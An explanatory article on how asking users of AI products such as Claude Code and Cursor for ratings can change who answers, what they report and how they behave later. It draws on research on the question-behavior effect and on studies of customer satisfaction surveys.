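# How asking users for ratings changes the interactions AI feedback systems measure

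## What a feedback request is and what it can change

A feedback request is a message asking a user to rate or comment on a product. Makers of AI products routinely send these requests, for example as a short question after a chatbot or coding assistant finishes a task. Companies use the ratings to monitor how well a model serves people and to compare versions. Some also train models on the ratings, converting each one into a reward signal, a number that scores the model's response during training.

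A rating request is part of the interaction the rating is meant to measure. It comes at a moment the company chose, takes some of the user's attention, and may prompt a judgment the user would not otherwise have made. The uses above all assume that the interaction would have gone the same way without the request.

### Two requests from coding tools

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that works in a programmer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. Some sessions display the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to *Data usage*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for the product, a response, including "Dismiss", records only the rating and no part of the conversation or code.

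A second question sometimes follows, about whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript. "Yes" uploads the conversation and the raw session log, including source code, after the software removes access keys in formats it recognizes. Anthropic keeps these files for up to six months. "No" and "Don't ask again" both send nothing, and "Don't ask again" also stops this second question from appearing in future sessions.

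The rating question appears at random in eligible sessions. Users can set the probability between 0 and 1, and if they don't, Anthropic sets it remotely. Installations that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud don't receive remote settings, so they default to 0.005, or one eligible session in 200. Users can stop the question by setting the probability to 0 or using a separate off switch. Turning off the product's usage reporting also stops it, so the users who care most about privacy may never be asked for a rating.

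Cursor, an AI code editor, asks "How did the agent do?" after some of the steps its agent completes. In 2026 a user objected to this on Cursor's forum, in a thread titled *Instrusive marketing needs to stop*. The company replied that the question had nothing to do with marketing and that the answers help it refine model behavior, but it could not offer a way to turn the question off. The user wrote back that, as a paying customer, they should not have to be "a guinea pig".

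### Requests and buttons

Many AI products also let users rate a response without being asked, for example with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons in a chat window. Users may not notice the icons, and those who do decide for themselves when to use them. A rating given this way is a volunteered rating, while one given in reply to a feedback request is a solicited rating. Both kinds may be stored in the same database.

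Clicking a thumb can also let a company use more of the user's data than answering a survey does. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its consumer products, when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may use it for research, studying user behavior and training models. OpenAI may likewise train on conversations that ChatGPT users rate with a thumb, even if those users have opted out of training. By contrast, Anthropic calls the Claude Code session survey "a simple product satisfaction metric" and says it does not train on the responses.

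A product requests feedback when it prompts the user for it, however mildly, rather than only providing a button. InDebted, a debt-collection company, runs AI assistants that ask "How helpful was this answer?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The question appears below the latest reply after several answers, and the user can pick "Not now" or keep typing. The interruption is mild, but it is still a request because the user did not open the question.

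One Claude Code feature works as a feedback request under its default setting but not under its "quiet" setting. Claude can draft a feedback report on its own for the user to review and send. By default, a card appears above the input box when a draft is ready, up to three times in a session. The card is in effect a request for feedback with the comment already written. The quiet setting removes the card and leaves only a count of waiting drafts at the bottom of the screen, so the user can still review and send the same reports but isn't prompted to.

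### Who answers, what they report, what they do next

A request can change who answers. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 700 are satisfied and 300 are not. If the screen has only a rating button, and 1% of the satisfied users and 7% of the dissatisfied ones click it, the company receives 7 favorable ratings and 21 unfavorable ones, so 25% are favorable. If the company then sends everyone a request and 10% of each group reply, it receives 70 favorable ratings and 30 unfavorable ones, so 70% are favorable.

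Users in this example hold the same opinions of the product in both cases, and only the set of opinions that reach the company changes. The difference between people who answer a request and people who do not is called response selection, and a shift in it can change an average substantially without any psychological effect. Here the request makes the ratings more accurate, because if both groups reply at the same rate, as assumed, the solicited ratings match the true share of 70%. If satisfied users were more likely to reply, the solicited ratings would be too favorable.

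A request can also change the rating the same person gives. Someone who would have clicked thumbs-down right after an error may give a middling score if asked at the end of an hour's work. Someone with no particular opinion may make one up to dismiss the question, or give the product a lower rating because it asked.

Finally, the request may change what people think and do afterward. They may come back more or less often, trust the product more or less, word their next instruction differently, or rate differently the next time. This is called measurement reactivity, a term common in health research for a change in a person's attitudes or behavior that comes from measuring them. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for changes in behavior, emotions and the data people give about themselves, so its definition also covers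 a rating that shifts because of how or when the company asked for it.

A feedback request can affect people who don't answer it. In a blog post, *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole*, a paying user who had opted out of helping to improve Anthropic's models described worrying that typing a single digit in reply to the Claude Code question might hand over the whole session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it does not. Even so, the question gave this user a reason to distrust the product, and no rating would have shown that. One blog post and one forum complaint cannot show how common such reactions are, but they do show that it is not safe to assume a question has no effect on people who leave it unanswered, which matters for the arithmetic below.

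### Notation, and two effects to keep apart

Four symbols are enough to keep these changes separate:

- Z is the request. Z = 1 if the product sends one to the user and 0 if it does not.
- A is the answer. A = 1 if the user gives a rating and 0 if the user ignores or dismisses the question.
- R is the rating itself, which the company sees only when A = 1.
- Y is some later behavior, such as whether the user comes back the following week.

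Product logs can be coded with the same scheme. Organizations that monitor their own use of Claude Code can record one event when the survey appears (Z = 1) and another when the user responds, including what the user selected (A and R). According to Anthropic's documentation, the events from one survey share an identifier. The same monitoring counts sessions and active time, and either could serve as Y. Anthropic counts "Dismiss" as a response, so an analyst who sets A = 1 for every response will overstate how many people gave a rating.

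When a company randomly chooses whom to ask for a rating, the effect of being asked is the average difference in an outcome between the people it asks and the people it doesn't, whether or not they answer. For later behavior (Y), this is the average of Y when the company sends a request (Z = 1) minus the average of Y when it doesn't (Z = 0). The effect of answering is the change that giving the rating causes among only the people who answer because the company asked them.

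Suppose a company picks 20,000 users, sends a feedback request to a random half of them, and counts how many return the following week. For now, the other half can't leave a rating.

| Group | Users | Gave a rating | Returned the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,200 |
| No request | 10,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

The effect of being asked is 62% minus 60%, or 2 percentage points. Because chance alone made the groups, nothing else systematic separates them.

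Estimating the effect of answering from the effect of being asked requires assuming that the request did not affect the 9,000 people who left it unanswered. In that case, all 200 extra returns came from the 1,000 who answered, and answering raised their return rate by 20 percentage points. In general, the effect of answering is the effect of being asked divided by the share of people who answered because of the request, here 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20.

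Now suppose the request irritated some of the people who closed it, and 90 of them stayed away the next week as a result. The table would look the same, but answering would have to have caused 290 extra returns instead of 200, an effect of 29 points. The table therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

Comparing people who answered with people who did not mixes response selection with reactivity. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 people who answered came back, as did 5,350 of the other 9,000. The return rates are 85% and about 59%, a gap of nearly 26 points. But the people who answered were already more likely to return, and 65% of them would have come back without any request. The gap therefore overstates the 20-point effect of answering, even if the request had no effect on those who ignored it. Response selection would produce a gap even if answering had no effect.

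A permanent thumbs button changes the calculation slightly, because some people use it without being asked. If 200 people in the group without a request rate the product anyway, the request has produced only 800 additional ratings, and the same 200 extra returns imply an effect of 25 percentage points per additional rating. This assumes that the request doesn't affect people who would have rated anyway.

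The effect of being asked usually matters most to a company deciding whether to send requests, because it includes the annoyance of everyone who closed the question without answering. The effect of answering matters more to someone who wants to know why behavior changed.

### When a reaction distorts a comparison

Measurement can change people without biasing a comparison between groups. In their recommendations for randomized health trials, French and colleagues stress that this reactivity is not enough by itself to bias the estimate of a treatment's effect. The same reasoning applies to comparing two versions of an AI model. If users of both versions receive the same requests at the same rate, and the requests raise the return rate by 2 points in each group, the measured difference between the versions is still correct.

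The comparison goes wrong when the feedback request works differently in the two groups. If a company surveys users of a new model more often than users of the old one, it is comparing survey schedules as well as models. The request may also interact with the product. A question could remind users of whether the task they just tried failed or succeeded, and the version that fails more would then lose more users than it would from its failures alone. French and colleagues also describe how the burden of measurement can make people leave a trial, perhaps more in one group than in the other.

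Feedback requests can distort monitoring more easily than a comparison, because monitoring has no second group to cancel out their effect. If a company doubles the rate of its requests in March, the average rating may change that month even if the model does not.

### Questions about satisfaction and questions about intentions

The likely size of such reactions depends partly on what the question is about. "How is Claude doing this session?" asks for a judgment of what has already happened, while "Do you plan to use Claude Code tomorrow?" asks about a specific future act. Much of the research on questions that change behavior concerns people's own actions and plans. The question-behavior effect is the change in later behavior that comes from answering a question about that behavior. The "mere-measurement effect" is an older name for much the same finding. *Asking questions changes health-related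 behavior*, a systematic review, treats the effect as one example of measurement reactivity. Much of the evidence it considers comes from studies that compared people asked to complete a questionnaire with a control group, so the result is an effect of being asked in the sense above. Earlier reviews had found small average effects that varied a good deal from study to study.

A satisfaction question does not ask about a future action, so those results do not automatically apply to it. But questions can affect people without mentioning the future. French and colleagues also cite randomized studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who did not.

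## Whether and why answering a question changes later behavior

Research on whether questions change behavior started by asking people to predict what they would do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, asked others nothing, and then made the request to both groups. In one experiment the request was to collect money for a charity, and in another it was to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. According to Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed to the socially desirable request, collecting money, compared with 4% of the others. For the undesirable request, singing, 40% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 68% of the others.

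Sherman wrote of the "self-erasing nature of errors of prediction". People tend to predict that they will behave better than they otherwise would, but after making the prediction they behave more like it, so part of the error disappears.

Companies survey people about their buying plans to forecast sales. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) tested whether the survey itself changes what people buy. They compared consumers who had answered a question about whether they meant to buy a car or a home computer with consumers who had not, and found that the question raised purchases. A forecaster who extrapolates from the surveyed group to the whole market will therefore predict too many sales, even if everyone answered honestly.

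### The size of the effect

Later researchers studied outcomes as different as flossing, voting and blood donation. To average such results, reviewers convert each one to a standardized mean difference, usually written d. It is the gap between the average outcome of people who received the questions and the average of people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within the groups differ from one another:

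d = (mean with questions − mean without questions) / standard deviation

Some reviews report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. In a study of 100 people, the correction changes the value by less than 1%.

Many of the outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether someone turned up for a vaccination. Researchers often convert these results to d by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81. In the earlier example of 20,000 users, a feedback request raised the share who returned from 60% to 62%. This increase corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.09 and a d of about 0.05. A d of 0.24, which psychologists still call small, would raise the same share to about 70%.

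That value of 0.24 comes from *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), which averaged 116 published tests. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) found a much lower value, 0.09, from 33 comparisons in randomized trials of health behavior. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* updated that review in 2020 with ten more trials, several of them large, and the estimate fell to 0.06.

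Two other reviews had broader inclusion criteria. Wilding and colleagues included almost any kind of question and found an effect size of 0.14. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) included unpublished work and found a correlation of 0.137, equivalent to a d of 0.28.

The most recent review, *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), concerns patients' own accounts of their health and wellbeing. It found a risk ratio of 1.17, meaning the starting rate is multiplied by 1.17. If 40% of patients would attend a health check without a questionnaire, about 47% would attend after one.

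| Review | What it averaged | Tests | Estimate (95% interval) | Share returning, if 60% return without questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | Questions about future behavior, published or not | 104 | d = 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) | 71% |
| Wood and colleagues | Intention and prediction questions, published only | 116 | d = 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 70% |
| Wilding and colleagues | Questions about behavior, plans, attitudes or satisfaction | 94 | g = 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) | 66% |
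| Rodrigues and colleagues | Randomized trials of health behavior | 33 | d = 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 64% |
| *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* | The same, with trials up to 2018 | 43 | d = 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 63% |
| Long and colleagues | Questionnaires for patients | 13 | Risk ratio = 1.17 (1.04 to 1.30) | 70% |

The last column only translates the estimates into a familiar unit. None of these reviews measured whether people came back to an AI product.

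### Why the estimates differ

The reviews' estimates differ partly because they included different kinds of studies. Wood and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.29 when researchers asked people to predict their behavior ("Will you exercise this week?"). When researchers asked about intentions ("Do you intend to?"), the effect was 0.12, which was not distinguishable from zero. Effects were larger for students (0.31) than for other people (0.12), and larger in laboratory studies (0.38) than in field studies (0.17).

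These differences overlap too much to separate their effects. All the studies that used only intention questions took place in the field, and most waited a long time before measuring behavior. Among laboratory tests, 91% measured behavior immediately after the question, compared with 4% of field tests. So prediction questions may seem to have a larger effect because behavior was measured sooner, or because the participants were students in a room with an experimenter. For field studies of unpaid adults who were not students, Wood and colleagues estimated the effect at between 0.10 and 0.20. The six online studies in Wilding and colleagues' review had an average effect of only 0.05, with an interval that just included zero.

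The effect also varies with the outcome measured. Spangenberg and colleagues included some studies that counted a stated intention or a signed commitment as behavior, though either is easier than the act itself. They also found larger effects on self-reported behavior than on behavior researchers observed. In Wilding and colleagues' review, the average effect size was 0.61 for flossing, from three tests, and 0.18 for purchases, from 14. For voting it was 0.06 and not distinguishable from zero, although a well-known 1987 experiment had reported that asking students whether they intended to vote the next day made them more likely to vote.

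Publication bias pushes all the estimates up. Researchers can easily give an extra questionnaire to a random half of the participants in some other study, and, as Rodrigues and colleagues point out, those who find no difference may never report it. Reviewers look for the missing results by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so if those with low or negative effects are absent, they were probably never published. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing and recalculates the average with them included. Wood and colleagues' estimate falls from 0.24 to 0.15 after adding 18 estimated missing studies, and Wilding and colleagues' falls from 0.14 to 0.08 after adding 20. The correction is rough, because the plot can also be lopsided when small studies really do produce larger effects, as short laboratory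 experiments on students might.

Flaws in individual studies can also bias the results. Participants may guess what the researchers expect or drop out of one group more than another, and papers may report only the outcomes that showed an effect. Wilding and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 in studies with a high or unclear risk of such biases and 0.07 in the 27 tests with a low risk. The riskier trials in the 2020 update did not show the same inflation, averaging 0.03. Its better trials also gave 0.07, although the two teams used different rules for grading studies.

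The strongest reason to doubt even that figure is that the average effect was close to zero in preregistered trials, where researchers publish their plan before collecting data and so cannot quietly drop a disappointing outcome. In the 2020 update, the 37 trials without a preregistered plan averaged 0.09. The six preregistered trials, which included 59,053 of the roughly 104,000 participants, averaged −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

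The six preregistered trials do not rule out an effect. About three quarters of their participants were in just two trials, one on bowel cancer screening and one on organ donor registration, and both questionnaires asked about anticipated regret, meaning how sorry people would feel if they did not act. Wood and colleagues found a smaller effect in studies that asked about regret (0.08) than in those that did not (0.26), and suggest that people may find such questions manipulative and resist them. The other four trials covered alcohol, sexual behavior and health checks. Together, the six trials are good evidence against a large effect that occurs with any question, but weaker evidence about the effect of a neutral question on a screen.

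### Answering, being asked, and being reminded

How researchers analyze a trial can matter more than any of this. Seven studies in Wilding and colleagues' review reported their results in two ways. The average effect was 0.08 when researchers counted everyone who had been sent a questionnaire, and 0.42 when they counted only the people who completed it.

The first figure, 0.08, is the effect of being asked. The second, 0.42, mixes the effect of answering with response selection, because it compares people who chose to answer with a control group in which nobody had made that choice. If being asked affected only the people who answered, the effect of answering would be roughly 0.08 divided by the share who answered. That would reach 0.42 only if fewer than one in five people answered. If half answered, the effect would be about 0.16, and selection would account for most of the 0.42.

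Trials of blood donation also show how hard it can be to separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of being contacted. In 2008 Gaston Godin and colleagues reported that donors who received a questionnaire gave blood more often, and that the difference was still visible a year later. A second Canadian trial by Godin's group and a Dutch trial by another team found no effect. As Rodrigues and colleagues note, the 2008 trial also sent reminders and thank-you notes, and 82% of people returned the questionnaire. The later trials sent no reminders and got back about half and about two thirds of their questionnaires. More people may have donated in the 2008 trial because more of them thought about the questions, or because the blood service wrote to them several times. Makers of AI products face the same ambiguity if they repeat a feedback request until the user responds, since each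 request also reminds the user of the product.

The sounder evidence suggests an average effect size below 0.1 outside the laboratory, which would raise a 60% return rate by at most about four percentage points. Results differ widely between studies, and the effect could be close to zero for some questions and much larger for others. Predicting the effect of a particular question requires some idea of how answering it changes behavior.

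### From the question to the act

The best-known explanation is that a question makes an attitude more accessible. To say whether they would buy something, people recall what they think of it. That opinion then comes to mind more easily when they choose, so they are more likely to act on it. A question should therefore make people more likely to choose things they like and less likely to choose things they dislike. Vicki Morwitz and Gavan Fitzsimons tested this in 2004 by asking people how likely they would be to try a foreign candy bar. The question had both effects on their choice of candy bars and no effect on their choice of other products in the category. An earlier paper, *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996), found that car owners asked about their buying plans became more likely to buy the brand they already drove.

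The accessibility explanation does not easily account for lasting effects. An opinion that a survey brings to mind should become less accessible within days, yet the blood donors in the 2008 study still differed after a year. Kenneth Chapman also found in 2001 that asking people directly for their attitude changed their behavior less than asking for their intention. If recalling the attitude were all that mattered, the direct question should work at least as well.

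Jack Feldman and John Lynch argued in 1988 that when people have no opinion to recall, they may construct an answer on the spot and later use it as if they had held it all along. This is called self-generated validity, because giving an answer can lead people to act in line with it. There is some evidence that people do construct answers this way. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, people in studies who talked aloud while filling in health questionnaires could be heard forming beliefs about matters they had hardly considered before.

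If the second step is right, stated intentions should match behavior better among people who were asked than among similar people who were not. Pierre Chandon, Morwitz and Werner Reinartz tested this with customers of a French online grocer and with large American samples of car and computer buyers. They predicted the intentions of customers who were never asked from the answers of similar customers who were. On the marketing site MarketingProfs, they reported that the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58% greater among surveyed consumers. At the grocer, one extra point on a five-point intention scale went with €52.71 more profit from a customer who had been asked, and €23.95 more from one who had not. So even when a survey doesn't change average purchases, it can make intentions look like a much better guide to behavior than they are among people who weren't surveyed.

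According to cognitive dissonance theory, the question "Will you recycle?" makes people uncomfortable by reminding them that they should recycle and often have not. Recycling is one way to relieve that discomfort. If this is right, relieving it another way should weaken the question's effect. Eric Spangenberg and colleagues found this result in 2003 when they had people affirm their own worth, an exercise known to reduce dissonance. But another study that year found that people who strongly prefer consistency, and so should be especially sensitive to dissonance, reacted no more than others.

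If dissonance explains the effect, paying people to complete a questionnaire should weaken it, because people feel less dissonance about doing something when they have a good outside reason for it. Wilding and colleagues' review describes a trial in which some people received a questionnaire about bowel screening, some received the same one with £5 for completing it, and a control group received an unrelated questionnaire. The share who returned their screening kit was 97.8% without the payment, 94.3% with it and 94.5% in the control group. This pattern fits the dissonance explanation, but the difference is small, and neither this trial nor any other study published by the time of the review measured whether participants felt discomfort.

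Jonathan Levav and Fitzsimons proposed in 2006 that answering a question changes behavior through mental simulation. To predict whether they will do something, people imagine doing it. If it is easy to imagine, they judge it likely to happen, which makes them more likely to do it. This explanation doesn't require people to have an attitude toward the behavior or a bad conscience. To test it, Levav and Fitzsimons varied how well the question's wording fitted what people already wanted. Someone who dislikes the idea of fatty food can picture avoiding it more easily than eating it, and questions about avoiding fatty food did change behavior more than questions about eating it.

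In the processing fluency explanation, the effect arises when the person later makes the choice. Deciding whether to buy something involves much the same mental steps as answering a question about buying it, and the steps are easier the second time. According to Chris Janiszewski and Elise Chandon, people mistake this ease for an inclination to buy. In a 2007 experiment, they asked some participants about one new brand of ice cream, some about two new brands, and some about buying ice cream in general, while a control group got no such question. Only the question about a single brand changed behavior. Asking about two brands makes both decisions easier, so neither brand gains an advantage. Participants had no existing attitudes toward the new brands, so accessibility cannot easily explain the result.

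Spangenberg and colleagues add a group of motivational explanations, in which answering creates or activates an intention that stays active until the person carries it out. In 2012, Anneleen van Kerckhove and colleagues found evidence for this. Asking about an intention affected later choices more than asking about an attitude did, and only the intention question's effect persisted as the delay before the choice grew.

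### Testing the explanations across studies

Each explanation is supported by at least one experiment, usually run by the people who proposed it. Two reviews have compared the explanations across the whole literature. Wood and colleagues found little support for accessibility, dissonance, simulation or fluency, while Spangenberg and colleagues found partial support for all four of their groups of explanations: attitudes, consistency (mainly dissonance), fluency and motivation.

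Neither team could test the mechanisms directly, because few of the original studies had measured them. Wood and colleagues had coders rate each study, for example on how uncomfortable its participants would feel if they failed to do what they had predicted, and checked whether higher ratings were associated with larger effects. They found no such association for discomfort. They did find one for their index of accessibility, but it explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for other features of the studies. Behaviors that should have been easier to picture showed smaller effects, the opposite of what would be expected if simulation caused the effect.

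Spangenberg and colleagues worked out what each group of explanations implied about 13 features of the question and the behavior, then counted how many of the predictions came true. For consistency, 7 of 12 did, compared with 5 of 10 for motivation, 2 of 7 for fluency and 2 of 8 for attitudes. Two of the five successes for motivation were predictions that a feature would make no difference, which noisy data will often confirm whether or not the theory is right. The features also overlapped, and the team examined them one at a time, so a single difference between laboratory and field studies could count for or against several predictions. The team describes the percentages of correct predictions as only a rough indicator.

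All the explanations imply a larger effect when the question closely matches the behavior, as when someone asks people about buying a particular brand this week and then records whether they did. Neither review team found this pattern, which counts against all the explanations. Spangenberg and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms may operate in different situations. If so, an average over all situations cannot show which one is at work in a given case.

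### What the explanations imply for a thumbs request

Suppose a chatbot asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a session, and its maker records who returns the following week. The explanations for why answering a question changes later behavior imply quite different results.

If the request makes attitudes more accessible, satisfied users should return more often and dissatisfied users less often, and the two effects can cancel. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 users were satisfied and 300 were not. If the request raises the return rate of the satisfied users by 3 points and lowers that of the others by 7, the product gains 21 users and loses 21. The average effect is zero, although the request changed what 42 people did. If the company then improved its model and asked the same question of 900 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users, it would gain 27 and lose 7, and could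 credit the improved model with the net gain of 20 that the question had produced.

Self-generated validity concerns users who had no view before they were asked. Someone who got an adequate answer and was about to close the window now has to decide whether it was good. If they tap thumbs-down to dismiss the question, they may later remember disliking the product. Ratings should then predict retention better among users who were asked than among those who were not, as intentions did at the French grocer. If a solicited thumbs-down is followed by a 10-point drop in return rate, an analyst may be wrong to expect the same drop among equally dissatisfied users who never saw a request.

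Dissonance should matter less for "Was this helpful?", because the question is about the product's conduct and a user who says no has broken no norm. Spangenberg and colleagues note that the one test in this literature of whether people act to stay consistent with their answers did not support the idea, which weakens the case for expecting users who tap thumbs-up to keep using the product for that reason. A question about the user's own conduct, such as "Did you check the code before accepting it?", would be more likely to cause dissonance.

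The simulation and motivation explanations imply that answering a thumbs request has little or no effect on whether users return, because users neither imagine a future session nor plan one when they answer. The fluency explanation implies that users who have rated once should find it easier to rate again, because answering another request is the most similar act. That would change the supply of ratings even if it did not affect how much people use the product.

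These are inferences from research on other kinds of questions, but they suggest what to look for. If asking for a rating makes some users more likely to return and others less likely, the effects can cancel, leaving the average return rate the same as if asking had no effect. Comparing users who had good sessions with users who had bad ones can distinguish these cases. The company would need to judge the sessions by something other than the rating, because it has no ratings from users it never asked.

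### From what people will do to how something went

Few of the studies in these reviews asked people to judge how something had gone. Wood and colleagues excluded studies of satisfaction and service evaluation. The trials in the two health reviews asked people about their behavior, their beliefs about it or their plans.

The review of patient-reported outcomes averaged 13 interventions from only seven articles. Several of those articles used questions about plans to attend a screening, a health check or a vaccination, which are less like rating requests than questions about how things are going, such as "How is your pain?" The average also included only articles that mentioned the question-behavior effect or one of its other names, which favors researchers who were looking for it. One of the nine articles in the wider review is closer to a rating request, because it found that the context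 of a questionnaire changed how people judged the impact of an illness, which is an evaluation rather than an act.

The available direct comparisons suggest that asking for an evaluation affects behavior less than asking about intentions. Chapman's and van Kerckhove's experiments both found smaller effects from questions about attitudes than from questions about intentions, and a thumbs rating is close to a report of an attitude. Questions about past behavior also have little effect: Wilding and colleagues found an average of 0.07 over 23 tests. Spangenberg and colleagues found smaller effects on familiar behaviors than on new ones, so a daily user of a coding assistant may also be harder to influence than the people in many of these studies.

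A thumbs request could still change later behavior despite being so brief. The number of questions made no detectable difference in either Wood and colleagues' or Wilding and colleagues' review, and many of the experiments that found an effect used a single question. The effect of repeated requests is less certain. An AI product may ask the same person for a rating dozens of times a year, but 87% of the studies Long and colleagues averaged exposed people to the questions only once, so there is too little variation to tell whether the effect grows or wears off with repetition.

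Wilding and colleagues included five tests of satisfaction questions, among them field experiments on customer surveys. The average effect was 0.16, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.32. This was larger than the effect of questions about past behavior and smaller than that of predictions, but not reliably different from either. For a 60% return rate, the interval corresponds to anything from almost no change to an increase of 13 percentage points.

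## What satisfaction surveys do to later use and spending

Several companies have let researchers track what customers bought after a satisfaction survey. These studies resemble a product's feedback request more closely than trials on voting or flossing do, because the company asks how something went and then records what the customer does. In some studies, surveyed customers spent far more than other customers, and in others they spent less. Much of this disagreement is due to differences in which customers the researchers compared.

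### A financial firm and two studies of car service

In *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects*, Dholakia and Morwitz (2002) randomly divided households in a financial services firm's client program into two groups. Interviewers telephoned one group to ask how satisfied they were with particular features of the program, and did not survey the other. The survey changed what customers bought, how many of the firm's products they used, how likely they were to leave and how profitable they were. The effects grew for several months and were still present a year later.

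Genroe's *How customer surveys can affect customer purchase behaviors*, a vendor's blog post, reports secondhand that surveyed customers were three times as likely to open new accounts and half as likely to leave. These effects, from one phone call, are far larger than any average in the reviews of the question-behavior effect.

*The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior*, a 2007 study of an American car-service company, compared customers who took a satisfaction survey with customers the company did not survey. Those who took the survey made more purchases, responded more strongly to promotions and spent more. The study concludes that the survey caused at least some of this difference, but it acknowledges that customers who agree to take surveys may already be better customers.

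In *Understanding the Effects of Post-Service Experience Surveys on Delay and Acceleration*, Dholakia, Singh and Westbrook (2010) studied a chain of oil-change shops, where customers are supposed to come back at regular intervals. According to Rice Business' *Customer Satisfaction Surveys Can Change What You Buy Next*, they compared 5,225 customers who had completed a survey with 6,148 whom the company had never invited to take one. Customers who completed the survey put off their next visit, but came back sooner for the visits after that.

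The researchers also interviewed more than 1,000 of the customers. According to strategy+business' *The Tricky Nature of Customer-Service Questionnaires*, people who had taken the survey remembered the visit more favorably and assumed the mechanics had done a more thorough job. They were more satisfied for up to nine months, and because they thought the car was in good shape, they saw less need to hurry back.

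An analyst would conclude that the survey drove customers away if they stopped counting after the first missed appointment, or that it brought customers back if they looked only at later visits. Surveying the same person again at the next visit could also prolong the delay. The oil-change company already avoided this by not surveying anyone again for up to two years.

### Asking for praise first

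*Mere Measurement “Plus”* (Bone, Lemon and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a survey raises spending more if it begins by asking what went well. The first experiment took place at an American chain of portrait studios, which printed a toll-free survey number on its receipts. For three months, the survey first asked 7,260 callers what had gone well on their visit. Another 14,468 callers went straight to the usual rating questions.

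Customers who began with the request for praise spent an average of $143.16 over the next year, 8% more than the $132.25 average for the other callers. Both groups had chosen to call, so comparing them is a fair test of the opening question, as long as the company assigned callers to the two versions without regard to how much they were likely to spend.

The experiment is much less informative about the survey itself. A further 5,338 customers, who had answered a survey in the past but did not call this time, spent only about $62. After adjusting for past spending, past ratings and local income, Bone and colleagues estimated that completing the survey was associated with about $83 more in spending. But the company gave callers a discount on their next visit, so people who had already decided to have more portraits taken had more reason to call. The discount may also have brought some callers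 back.

The second experiment included people who received no survey request. A company that sells software to businesses emailed a survey invitation to some of the people who had downloaded a free trial. Three days later it sent everyone, invited or not, a code for 20% off, and the researchers recorded purchases for 30 days.

| Trial users | Number | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Never invited | 10,628 | $0.17 |
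| Invited, did not answer | 8,198 | $1.27 |
| Answered the ordinary survey | 90 | $6.66 |
| Answered the survey that began with praise | 96 | $8.85 |

Bone and colleagues interpret each increase in spending as a separate effect: $1.10 from the invitation, $5.39 from answering and $2.19 from the request for praise. Only the $2.19 increase comes from comparing people who had all chosen to answer a survey, and it depends on very few purchases. Of the 186 people who answered either survey, about 24 (12.9%) bought the software. The two versions of the survey did not differ significantly in the share of people who bought or in how much each buyer spent.

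The $5.39 comes from comparing people who answered the survey with people who did not, and someone who is about to buy a program is more likely to answer questions about it. Even the $1.10 is doubtful, because the researchers kept only users who had opened the company's messages. Invited users had to open both the invitation and the discount email, while the others had to open only the discount email. The company meant to invite 60% of trial users, but invited users make up only 44% of the final sample, so this rule probably removed many more invited users than others. The invited users who remained had opened both messages and may have been more likely to buy anyway.

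### Comparing people who answered with people never asked

The same difficulty affects the earlier studies. When a company sends out a survey, its customers fall into three groups: people who answer, people who decline and people the company never asks. *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings* (Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi, 2007) points out that several well-known studies compare the people who answered with the people never asked and leave out those who declined. Dholakia and Morwitz did this, even though they had chosen at random whom to call.

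Excluding people who declined the survey reintroduces response selection into a randomized study. In the financial study, the customers who answered had more accounts with the firm before the survey than the control group did. The researchers adjusted for this but could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how much a customer liked the firm.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented company that has 10,000 customers. The company wants to survey the 1,000 with incomes over a million dollars, and calls 200 of them, chosen at random. Fifty agree to answer. Later, 250 of the 1,000 rich customers buy something, including 15 of the 50 who answered.

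| Rich customers | Number | Bought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Did not answer | 950 | 235 | 24.7% |

The table can't show whether answering the survey raised purchases, lowered them or had no effect. The 50 people who answered were about 5 percentage points more likely to buy than the 950 others, who include 150 people who declined and 800 whom the company never called. But those 50 may have liked the company's products more from the start. The table would be the same if 30% of them would have bought without the survey, which would mean it had no effect, or if 36% would have, which would mean it discouraged some of them from buying.

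The company's choice of whom to survey can also distort the comparison. In the example, an analyst who doesn't know that the company called only rich customers might compare the 50 who answered, 15 of whom (30%) bought something, with the other 9,950 customers, 1,985 of whom (about 20%) did. The apparent effect doubles to 10 points because rich customers buy more often. AI companies can make the same mistake if they request feedback only after long sessions, since people who have long sessions are probably heavier users.

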